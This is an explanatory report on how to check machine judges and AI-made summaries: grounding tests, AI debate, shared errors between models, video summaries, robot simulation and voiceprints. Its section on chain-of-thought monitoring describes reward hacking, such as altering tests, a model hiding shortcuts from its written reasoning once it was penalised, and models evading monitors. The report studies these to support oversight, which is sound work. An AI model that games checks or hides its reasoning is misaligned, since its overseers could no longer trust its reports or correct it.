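On 100 charts, for example, the judge LLaVA-OneVision changed its verdict on 24 after the truth-changing edit and on 3 after the harmless one, so its VGS was 0.21. It detected the false claim on 65 of the original charts, for a GEDR of 0.65. The gap between the two scores is 0.44, of which 0.03 comes from the verdicts that changed after the harmless edit. If the assumptions hold, the other 0.41 arises because the judge read 65 charts correctly before the truth-changing edit and only 24 after it. Its low VGS would then mostly reflect missed edits, not a tendency to ignore charts.

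Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets, and VGS was no higher than GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations. The gap was largest for Llama 3.2 Vision on 22 maps, each with one US state highlighted, where VGS was 0.00 and GEDR was 1.00. The judge's verdict never changed after an edit, but on the original maps it always preferred the text with the right state capital to the text with the wrong one. None of the judges tested without the maps scored above 64% on this task. At that rate, a judge would get all 22 right by luck about once in 18,000 attempts.

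Missed edits don't fully explain this case. Llama's average underlying score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edits, but the score rarely crossed the threshold between a favorable and an unfavorable verdict. When the researchers asked Llama directly about the relevant detail, its accuracy differed from its GEDR by 0.86, which implies that it was right on only about 14% of the maps, so the assumptions failed here. Still, the example shows that a VGS of 0 doesn't prove a judge ignored the picture, and that testers should look at the full scores as well as the final verdicts.

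Khanbayov and Kurban count six combinations as false alarms, meaning that VGS was below 0.20 and GEDR was above one half. One half is the highest GEDR a judge could expect without the picture. Four of the six GEDR values lie between 0.51 and 0.58, which is too close to one half to be convincing with at most 104 pictures. The other two, at 0.71 and 1.00, are much stronger. The fourth assumption also fails on two of the datasets because the relevant detail has only two possible values, so any misreading gives the false one.

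Their experiments also show a weakness in tests that remove the signal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 90% of the time when the picture was blank, but only 33% of the time when the picture came from a different question. A bank that tests its judge by removing the audio should therefore also test it by pairing the transcript with the recording of another call.

Khanbayov and Kurban worked only with images, but their remedy should be easy to adapt to sound. Before rejecting a judge that gave an actor's friendly and threatening readings the same score, the bank could give it the original recording with two descriptions, one of which misstates the tone. If the judge reliably picks the accurate description, it is using the recording, and the bank should look for another reason the scores didn't change.

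### Grounding is not accuracy

A judge can depend entirely on the recording and still be wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban give the example of a judge that always returns the opposite of the correct verdict. Its verdict changes whenever the correct one does, so it earns a perfect VGS of 1. Their GEDR would reveal the problem, because this judge never prefers the correct reasoning.

Real judges can make milder versions of the same mistake. When Park and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni-Instruct a clean clip and a noisy one, it chose the clean one only 26% of the time. That is worse than guessing without using the sound, which suggests that the model detected the noise but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

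A higher grounding score (VGS) doesn't guarantee better choices either. VisualPRM, a model trained to check reasoning about images, had the second-highest average VGS of the nine judges. But when it had to pick the best of several answers about a chart, it chose a wrong one 42% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 10% of the time, although its VGS on charts was just 0.04.

A judge may also respond to the wrong property of the sound. If the bank's actors speak more loudly when they try to sound threatening, a judge that gives loud voices lower scores will pass the test. It will then mark down agents who have loud voices or sit too close to the microphone, and miss those who threaten customers quietly.

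## Debate before a judge who cannot perceive the evidence

Suppose two audio-language models disagree about whether the bank's agent pressured a customer. The manager could listen to the whole call, or could let each model argue its case and then decide which has the better evidence. Researchers call the second approach debate. The judge may perceive little or none of the signal, and relies on each debater to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge and answers questions. A manager who asks one machine judge to explain its verdict is using a form of consultancy.

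### Revealing one pixel at a time

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise systems more capable than their human judges. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) reports a test of debate on images of handwritten digits that the judge couldn't see. Two programs saw each image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had six. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few pixels. It identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. With debate, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one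 false digit in advance.

Irving and colleagues stress that debate only works if the debaters can't falsify the evidence they show the judge. In their image experiment, the lying debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change their brightness. Debaters also can't usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin.

The outcome of a debate also depends on what evidence the rules allow. The programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest program couldn't disprove a false claim of "8" by pointing to a gap in the stroke. Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A debate about a phone call would have a similar flaw if the debaters could play speech but not silence, since a long pause before the customer's "yes" might be the best evidence of pressure.

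### Text debates with verified quotations

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story. A program checked whether each quotation matched the text exactly, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the verified ones. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

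| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Consultancy was at a disadvantage because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Still, as the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

This result depended on the quotations. AI judges did worse when they saw arguments without quotations and best when they saw quotations without arguments. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

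*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. When only the debaters could read the source article, debate helped all but the weakest judge. But every judge did better still by reading the article itself, so a manager who has time to listen to the relevant part of a call should do that. Debate made little difference when the judge had the same information as the debaters. In the one task that used images, the judge could see them too, and debate was not significantly better than answering directly.

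Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose the answer it defended, which is closer to how people normally use AI advice. Judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

### Vision models before a text-only judge

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested debate with a judge that had no access to the images at all. The experiment had four steps:

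1. Four vision-language models answered questions from three datasets. MME has yes-or-no questions about pictures, MathVista has mathematical problems with diagrams, and MMMU has college-level questions.
2. For each pair of models, the researchers kept only the questions on which the two models gave different answers. Each model then defended its own answer.
3. Both models described the image and argued for two rounds.
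4. A text-only model read the question, the descriptions and the arguments. It rated each argument's premises and checked them against the same debater's description, then gave its verdict. On multiple-choice questions, it could reject both answers.

The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions.

| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
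| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 28.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 5.5 |

The gain from debate shrinks from 28.6 points for the weakest model to 5.5 for the strongest because the "Debate" column measures the judge's verdicts on disputes between two models, not an improvement in one model. Molmo-O was usually wrong when it disagreed with another model, so the judge could do much better by siding with its opponent. Qwen2.5-VL was already right in 55% of its disputes, so the judge had less room to improve on its answers.

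A judge that chose between the two answers at random would be more accurate than Molmo-O alone. If the four models had equally many disputes, random choice would be right about 42% of the time, the average of the "Alone" column. On that assumption, debate beat guessing by about 17 points, but in Qwen2.5-VL's disputes it beat always believing that model by only 5.5 points. Adhikari and Lapata also report that results got worse when one model was far more accurate than the other, presumably because the judge sometimes rejected the better model's correct answers. An organization that knows which of its models is best should compare debate with trusting that model.

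The judge had 32 billion parameters, against about 7 billion for each debater, and its developers had trained it for reasoning. So it may have solved some of the mathematical problems itself once it had a description of the diagram. The results don't separate the value of the arguments from the value of the two descriptions.

The clearest evidence for debate is that each model persuaded the judge about as often as it was right, whereas in consultancy every model except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the judge more often than it was right. The judge's written reasons were also useful as training material. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, improved from 45.3% to 52.1% on average after training on reasons from debates about other datasets, but fell to 43.4% after training on reasons from consultancy.

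The judge had no equivalent of Khan and colleagues' verified quotations. Its instructions limited debaters to what they observed in the image, but nothing enforced this. Checking a debater's arguments against its own description catches contradictions, but it doesn't catch a nonexistent object that the debater describes consistently. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with an invented description, and suggest giving future judges partial access to the image.

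### Substitutes for quotations in audio

A program can verify a written quotation by searching for the exact words. Three kinds of evidence could play a similar part in a debate about a recording:

| Evidence | What the judge can rely on | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clip with start and end times | The sound comes from that point in the recording | What the speaker meant, and what happened just before |
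| An instrument reading, such as loudness or the length of a pause | The same program gives the same number for the same passage | Why the voice got louder, or why the speaker paused |
| A narrow question, such as whether the agent asked again after "no" | A few seconds of listening can usually settle it | Whether the answer settles the larger dispute |

An audio clip is suitable evidence for a human judge, as long as trusted software cuts it and the debater's caption doesn't prime the judge. A text-only judge would have to rely on measurements. *Multi-Source Evidence Fusion for Audio Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that could supply them. It ranks audio tools in four tiers, partly by whether they give the same result every time. If an audio-language model's observations contradict the tools' results, the system runs more tools on that part of the recording. The model that chooses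 the final answer receives the observations but not the answers that the audio-language models preferred, so it can't copy them.

A reproducible measurement can still be misleading. For example, software may reliably report that the agent became louder at 4 minutes 12 seconds when only the connection had improved.

Debate could be most useful for claims that something never happened. An opponent can disprove the claim that an agent never raised its voice with one clip, though no single clip can prove it. If the opponent searches the whole call and finds nothing, that is evidence for the claim, but its strength depends on how reliably the opponent detects a raised voice. Suppose the agent raises its voice in 5% of calls. If an opponent that detects 90% of those calls finds nothing, the chance that the agent raised its voice in this call falls to about 0.5%. If the opponent detects only 30%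 of them, the chance is still about 3.6%.

Short clips would also save time. If two models disagree about 8% of the bank's 10,000 calls, and each model can play three ten-second clips per call, the manager would hear about 13 hours of audio instead of 1,667.

### Debates about sound

No published experiment seems to have tested whether debate helps a judge who can't hear the recording. Researchers have mostly used debate to improve the answers of systems that can hear it. *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge* (2026) reports that the third-placed team in the contest for AI agents significantly reduced hallucinations by having models criticize one another's hypotheses. The winning team instead combined more than 40 audio tools and re-examined the recording when its system's confidence was low.

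*Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on debate about sound. Models had to judge whether the two speakers in a conversation knew each other. The speakers did in 73% of the 607 conversations, so a model could reach 73% accuracy by always answering "yes". The researchers therefore emphasize macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for acquaintances and strangers, on which always answering "yes" scores only 42%.

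With sound alone, GPT-audio-1.5 scored 44.6%, and a standard debate among three copies of it raised the score to 50.8%. When the model also had a transcript, debate raised the score from 53.8% to 63.2%. Guan and colleagues suggest that debate works better with text because debaters can quote explicit evidence from it. This is plausible, but the models may also have extracted too little from the recordings to argue usefully.

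A comparison with people supports this second explanation. On a sample of 50 conversations, people who only listened scored 62.8%, while the models' best method scored 56.9%. With transcripts alone, a single text model scored 68.8% and people scored 57.8%. The recordings therefore seem to contain evidence that the models missed, although the listeners often disagreed with one another.

A judge who can't hear a recording has more to gain from debaters who can. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), earlier work found that debate between models not trained to debate helped only when the critic could classify answers better than the judge. Any model that can extract useful information from the audio meets this condition if the judge has no other way to learn what is in the recording. But the judge may already have most of that information from the transcript.

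### Persuasive mistakes

Human judges also bring their own beliefs to a debate, as a manager would after reading a summary of a call. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using written claims about unfamiliar technologies. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

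That is a real improvement, but guessing would have scored 50%. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, too few to show that accuracy after the debate was better than guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain among people judging claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell by 1.3 points with consultancy.

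Debate can also favor the better speaker. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes "persuasive hallucinations", in which one model's confident but unfounded argument persuades other models that had judged correctly. A dishonest debater may also build an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find a short rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) traces this "obfuscated arguments" problem to experiments from 2020.

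The best reply is Khan and colleagues' finding that greater persuasive skill helped the correct side more than the incorrect one. But their debaters had verified quotations, so the result may not carry over to debates like Adhikari and Lapata's. The bank could sensibly disregard any claim about a call that comes without a clip or a measurement. The manager could even review the clips and measurements before reading the arguments.

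### Errors that both models share

Adhikari and Lapata's method starts a debate only when two models disagree. If both models describe a threatening agent as friendly, no debate starts and the manager never learns about the call.

Language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

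*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures what this does to a panel of machine judges. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ̄, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

The average correlation among the nine judges was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges, or 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

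Poor recordings may make the problem worse. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) compared 14 models that handle several modalities. Of the examples that at least one model in a pair failed, the average share that both failed rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to 0.49 when all three modalities were severely corrupted. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because models that fail more often will overlap more by chance. But a second model is still a less useful check when the phone line is bad, which is when the bank most needs one.

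To see how shared errors limit debate, suppose two models each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict on a share *e* of calls, and both are wrong on a share *c*. They then disagree on 2(*e* − *c*) of the calls. If the judge settles a share *a* of these disputes correctly, the final error rate is

$$E = c + 2(e-c)(1-a)$$

Suppose each model is wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 calls. The table shows how many wrong verdicts remain after debate with each of two judges. One settles 60% of disputes correctly, about the level in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment, and the other is always right.

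| | Calls in dispute | Wrong verdicts, 60% judge | Wrong verdicts, perfect judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors (both wrong on 100 calls) | 1,800 | 820 | 100 |
| Shared errors (both wrong on 600 calls) | 800 | 920 | 600 |

With shared errors, a judge that settles 60% of disputes correctly removes only 80 of the 1,000 mistakes, and even a perfect judge leaves 600. A judge that settles only half correctly removes none in either case.

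One remedy is to assign each model a side, so that a debate takes place even when the models agree. In *DVAR* (2026), one agent has to argue that a video is AI-generated, and the other has to explain the same features as natural. The bank could likewise assign one model to search every call for evidence of pressure. This costs more, and it works only if the model can find the evidence when assigned to look for it.

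There is some reason to think that at least one model in a group can often answer correctly when the majority is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and a majority vote on only 84.3%. A debate would give the minority a chance to show its evidence, although with 15 models some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

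The bank should also have people listen to some of the calls on which the models agree. In the example with shared errors, the models agree on 9,200 calls and are wrong about 600 of them. A random sample of 50 of those 9,200 calls would take a little over eight hours to hear and would have a 97% chance of including at least one of the mistakes.

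## Video, robot actions and signals no human sense can read

The bank's manager can settle many disputes about a call by playing a few seconds of it. Other signals make this harder or impossible. In a warehouse where robots sort and stack crockery, cameras film the robots, and people can understand the video, but nobody has time to watch all of it. The control software sends each arm a stream of joint angles, which matter only because of what the arm then does. The robots' radar units and neural networks produce numbers that no human sense can interpret.

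| Signal | Machine-made account | Independent check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long video | A summary with times | Watch the cited moments; insert footage of known events |
| Robot movements | A predicted result or success rate | Run the movements in simulation, then in some real trials |
| Designed DNA or proteins | A predicted function | Make the molecule and measure what it does |
| Radar and other raw sensor data | A list of objects and distances | Place an object at a known distance |
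| A model's internal activations | Another program's score, or the model's written reasoning | Test on cases with known answers; examine what the model did |

### Long video

A warehouse with twenty cameras running day and night records 480 hours of video a day, which would take 60 people a full eight-hour shift to watch. The manager would instead read a summary from a video-language model, which takes in video and answers in text.

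Such summaries can leave out a lot. In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) spliced a clip from another video into the start, middle or end of 1,000 videos of everyday activities. They also varied how closely the clip resembled the rest, producing 9,000 test videos averaging 199 seconds. The open-source models they tested omitted at least one original event from nearly every caption, and more than half of the original events overall. These models also invented or misdescribed an event in at least 70% of their captions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o did better.

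Counting captions with any omission is a harsh measure because the videos had about six events each. A model that missed each event 10% of the time would omit something from 47% of its captions. Missing half the events is much more serious. A language model did the scoring, so these figures are also partly machine-made.

Lee and colleagues blame a bias toward coherent stories, which leads models to drop events that don't fit or to invent links between them. This would be a problem in a warehouse, where the manager most needs to know about events that don't fit, such as a robot dropping a crate during a quiet shift.

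Video models also usually process only a sample of the frames. If a model receives one frame every ten seconds, it has a 20% chance of receiving a frame from a two-second accident. Lee and colleagues made each inserted clip at least an eighth as long as the original video so that sampling wouldn't skip it. Real accidents can be far shorter, so omissions might be more common in the warehouse than in this experiment.

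It is also unclear what a good summary should contain. *LVSum* (2026) compared the moments that models and people selected from long videos, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.10, the best result for a model, but people scored only 0.13 against one another. The models' summaries were also too long, gave imprecise times, and described objects or actions that the footage didn't show. Imprecise times are a particular nuisance because they make it harder for the manager to find the right moment to check.

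A developer's multiple-choice test scores may make a video summarizer look better than it is. According to *SmartSight* (2025), video models tend to make up more details when they write free descriptions than when they answer multiple-choice questions.

Many of the mistakes newer models make are still visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception errors caused 73% of all wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%).

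The 73% is partly due to the exam's design, since 58% of the questions included an image. A machine judge also assigned the causes, though a second judge found nearly the same share, 72%. The exam used still images, and the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so its error rates don't carry over to warehouse video. But a video summarizer also has to count objects, judge positions and recognize partly hidden things, and do so repeatedly. If it got each detail right 97% of the time, independently, only 54% of summaries with 20 details would have no errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that includes tracking tasks, also finds consistent weaknesses.

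Asking a model to think longer may not help much on visual tasks. Kelly and colleagues counted a question as solved only after 16 correct answers in a row, four to each of four versions of the question. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision. People did best on the visual questions, and their pattern of difficulty was the opposite of the models'. Human spot-checks should therefore be especially useful for video.

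Those checks can start with items that another model has flagged. For *MELON* (2026), a collection of long videos with written summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash screened 3,600 videos and flagged 617 as possibly having an inaccurate summary. Three annotators then reviewed those 617. The paper also reports that human review found 97% of a set of samples free of errors, and concludes that the model catches most errors. If that rate applies to the 2,983 videos the model did not flag, about 90 of them still have a faulty summary.

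The warehouse could also use the splicing method by staging a dropped crate, inserting the footage into an ordinary shift, and checking whether the incident appears in the summary. Changing one detail of the scene, as Khanbayov and Kurban did with pictures, would test whether the summary matches the footage. These tests measure only how well the summarizer reports the kinds of incident that somebody thought to stage.

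### Checking by consequence

The practical check on a list of joint angles is to carry out the movement, measure the result and compare it with the claim. Simulation makes this cheaper and safer, and *SimFoundry* (2026) shows how far it can be trusted. The system builds simulated versions of real scenes and runs robot policies in them. A policy is the program that chooses a robot's movements. These are the success rates on two tasks:

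| Policy | Stacking dishes, real | Stacking dishes, simulated | Storing a marker, real | Storing a marker, simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 100% | 34% | 48% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 60% | 20% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

The simulated and real rates have correlations of 0.88 for dishes and 0.92 for the marker. Correlation ignores the overall level, however, so a simulator can score well on it while getting every success rate badly wrong. Robotics researchers often add a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation:

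$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

Here *R* is a policy's real success rate, *S* is its simulated success rate and *N* is the number of policies. For each policy, the formula looks at the pairs that the simulator ranks in the wrong order and finds the one with the largest gap in real success rate. The score is 0 on both tasks because the simulator never ranked a worse policy above a better one.

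If a developer claims that π0.5 is better than π0 at storing a marker, the simulation supports the claim. If the developer claims that π0 succeeds about half the time, the simulated rate of 4% seems to refute the claim, although it is true. The simulation also can't distinguish between two policies that both score 0%. The good ranking is limited evidence too, because a random order of three policies would be right one time in six.

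Other simulators overestimate how often robots succeed. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports success rates that were slightly higher in simulation than in reality. Overestimating is more dangerous than underestimating if a company uses the simulator to decide whether a robot is ready.

Some simulations also use a machine judge. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), software predicted what six policies would do in 90 sessions each and generated videos of the results. GPT-5 then watched the videos and decided whether each attempt had succeeded. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. That is strong evidence that the method can compare policies but, as with the machine judges that ranked voice systems, weaker evidence that any one verdict was right. A simulator that tracks the position of every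 object doesn't need a judge. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) measured success from those positions, partly because recording robots' successes by hand is tedious and introduces bias.

A few real trials can correct a simulator's bias. Suppose the warehouse runs 1,000 simulated attempts and 40% succeed. It then runs 50 attempts both in reality and in simulation, with success rates of 90% and 45%. Adding the 45-point difference to the original 40% gives an estimate of 85%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a more careful version of this method. In its experiments, the correlations between real and simulated results were only 0.72 and 0.59, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by a little over 25% and 20%, respectively, so most of the physical testing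 was still necessary.

Tests that judge an AI system by the results of its actions miss any result that nobody measures. A robot that stacks every dish but swings its arm through a space where people sometimes stand would still score 100% on stacking. These tests can also miss rare failures. Even if a robot succeeds in all 90 of its trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in 30.

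A reviewer can read the letters of a DNA or protein sequence designed by an AI model but usually can't tell from them what the molecule will do. If a model predicts that a protein will bind to a virus, a laboratory can make the protein and measure the binding, but that experiment doesn't show whether the protein also binds to something in the human body. If a design might be dangerous, making it is a poor first check, so reviewers have to begin with software that compares the sequence with known hazards.

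### Radar and internal activations

Radar is fairly easy to check, even though humans can't sense it. Software turns the raw echoes into a list of objects with distances and speeds. Engineers can put a metal reflector ten meters away and see whether the list has an object at ten meters. They can also compare the list with a camera's view, as long as the two sensors don't fail under the same conditions. An empty list is harder to trust, because some objects reflect radar poorly, and a test with an easily detected reflector doesn't show whether the radar would detect them.

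A neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, have no such obvious reference. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize a property from these numbers. They often train probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering a program's tests instead of fixing the program. The probe's score is a machine-made summary of the activations, and researchers can check it on responses they already know to be honest or dishonest.

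### Written reasoning as a report

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps but not the computation that produced them. A chain of thought is therefore also a machine-made summary, written by the model under review.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a model that read another model's reasoning could detect reward hacking in coding tasks far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Even GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model by reading its reasoning.

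But the reasoning may not match what the model does. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Most of the 132 came from small, fast models. A reviewer can catch this kind of mismatch by comparing the steps with the answer, but that comparison won't reveal something the reasoning leaves out.

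Google created such omissions by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly exposed to a model's written reasoning. Open mention of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning, the frequency of such words stayed about the same throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall, although the comparison covers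 only two runs.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that shortcuts rose by the same 26%. Those its reasoning didn't mention would increase from about 11 to 46, while those it openly mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. The model could still use 61% fewer hacking-related words by saying less about each shortcut. A reviewer who counted those words would see a large improvement even though the behavior had become worse. Google could detect the change because it also examined the solutions.

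If training penalizes a model for what it reports, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and training may favor whichever is easier to learn. A clean report then becomes weaker evidence of good behavior. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the reasoning they use to monitor it. This rule has a drawback, since OpenAI found that adding a monitor to training could produce more capable and better-behaved models when the training pressure was light.

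How much harm a monitor's mistakes do depends on whether the model can learn to exploit them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared real monitors with simulated ones that made errors at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. With the simulated 90% monitor, hacking earned an average reward of about 0.8, compared with 1.25 for trying to solve the problem, and the model had no pattern of errors to exploit. High accuracy before training may therefore be a poor guide to how well a monitor will perform during training.

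Some internal monitors seem to keep working after training. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), researchers used readings of a model's activations to adjust its rewards, and hacking stayed low in all three runs. Afterward, the monitors still flagged nearly all of 278 known hacking responses, with few false alarms among 275 others. Direct penalties worked less reliably. But the test used the same responses before and after training, so it doesn't show whether the monitors would recognize a new kind of hack. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which monitors trained on hacks researchers had prompted could miss hacks that emerged during training.

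Leaving the reasoning out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays informative either. The same paper cites evidence that training on outputs alone can make reasoning more obscure, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that a flawed reward can too. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity. The technology news site TNW (2026) reports that they asked developers to measure how well reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It also reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

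A safer arrangement keeps at least one check out of training and bases it on what the model did. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in computer tasks so that software can detect whether a model uses them, regardless of its stated reasoning. The warehouse could similarly plant a shortcut in a robot's task, such as a sensor that registers a crate as stored when the robot merely covers it. If the manager trains the robots to earn good video summaries, someone will have to count the crates, because the summaries can no longer be the main evidence that the robots are working properly.

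## Voiceprints and the claims made for them

In the 1960s, American police began to identify anonymous callers from spectrograms, pictures that show how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. A trained examiner compared the caller's spectrogram with a suspect's and decided whether the same person had spoken. Promoters called the pictures "voiceprints" and claimed that they were about as reliable as fingerprints. Nobody had shown this under realistic conditions, and later tests suggested that voiceprints were less reliable. An organization that relies on a machine judge can overrate it in much the same ways.

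### What an examiner did with two spectrograms

Michigan State Police's *Voice Identification Research*, a report on work done between 1968 and 1970, describes how the sound spectrograph worked. The machine played a short recording repeatedly. On each pass, a filter let through a different band of frequencies, and a stylus darkened the paper wherever that band contained energy. In the finished picture, time runs from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. In *Selected Topics in Forensic Voice Identification* (1993), FBI agent Bruce Koenig explains that the dark horizontal bands, called formants, show resonances of the speaker's vocal tract, and the fine vertical lines show vibrations of the vocal cords.

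Examiners needed the same words from both speakers, so they often had the suspect repeat what the caller had said. In the Michigan research, examiners first scanned the pictures quickly and discarded the voices that looked clearly different. They then folded the remaining pictures and laid them over the caller's. If they still couldn't decide, they counted points of similarity, such as the height and slope of the formants, and favored the voice with the most. Under standards published in 1991, examiners chose one of seven verdicts, from "identification" through "inconclusive" to "elimination". *Person Authentication by Voice*, by Bonastre, Bimbot and colleagues, notes that verdicts at the two extremes were rare.

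The comparison with fingerprints is misleading because the ridges on a finger hardly change, while nobody says a word exactly the same way twice. Mood, speed, emphasis, a cold or a different telephone can all alter a voiceprint. Similarity alone therefore can't show that two recordings come from one person, as Morrison and Thompson explain in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*. An examiner also needs to know how much one person's speech varies and how often different people sound alike. If 80% of same-speaker pairs share some feature but 40% of different-speaker pairs also do, finding it gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.

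Examiners had no such figures. According to *Voiceprint* (Thomas, 1981), speech scientists could not yet tell which features of a spectrogram reflect the speaker and which reflect the word. The spectrograph's designers had wanted it to show differences between words, not between people.

Lawrence Kersta, the method's main promoter, told examiners to look for similarities between matched pictures and disregard differences, on the assumption that the differences were normal variation in one person's speech. Under this rule, differences could not count against a match, even though they might just as well have shown that the speakers were two people.

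### Kersta's experiment

Kersta had worked for many years with spectrograms at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where engineers had developed the machine that produces them. He published his results in *Nature* in December 1962. His examiners were high-school girls with a week's training. *Voice Identification and Elimination Using Aural-Spectrographic Protocols* (Poza and Begault, 2005) reports that the girls matched single words spoken in isolation by 12 people and made errors 0 to 3% of the time.

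Kersta's test was easy. It used isolated words, which avoided the changes in pronunciation that neighboring words cause. It also used a closed set, meaning that every voice to be identified belonged to one of the known speakers. The girls could compare all the pictures freely and only had to find the best match. They could never make the most serious mistake in a police case, which is to name an innocent suspect when the real caller isn't among the suspects.

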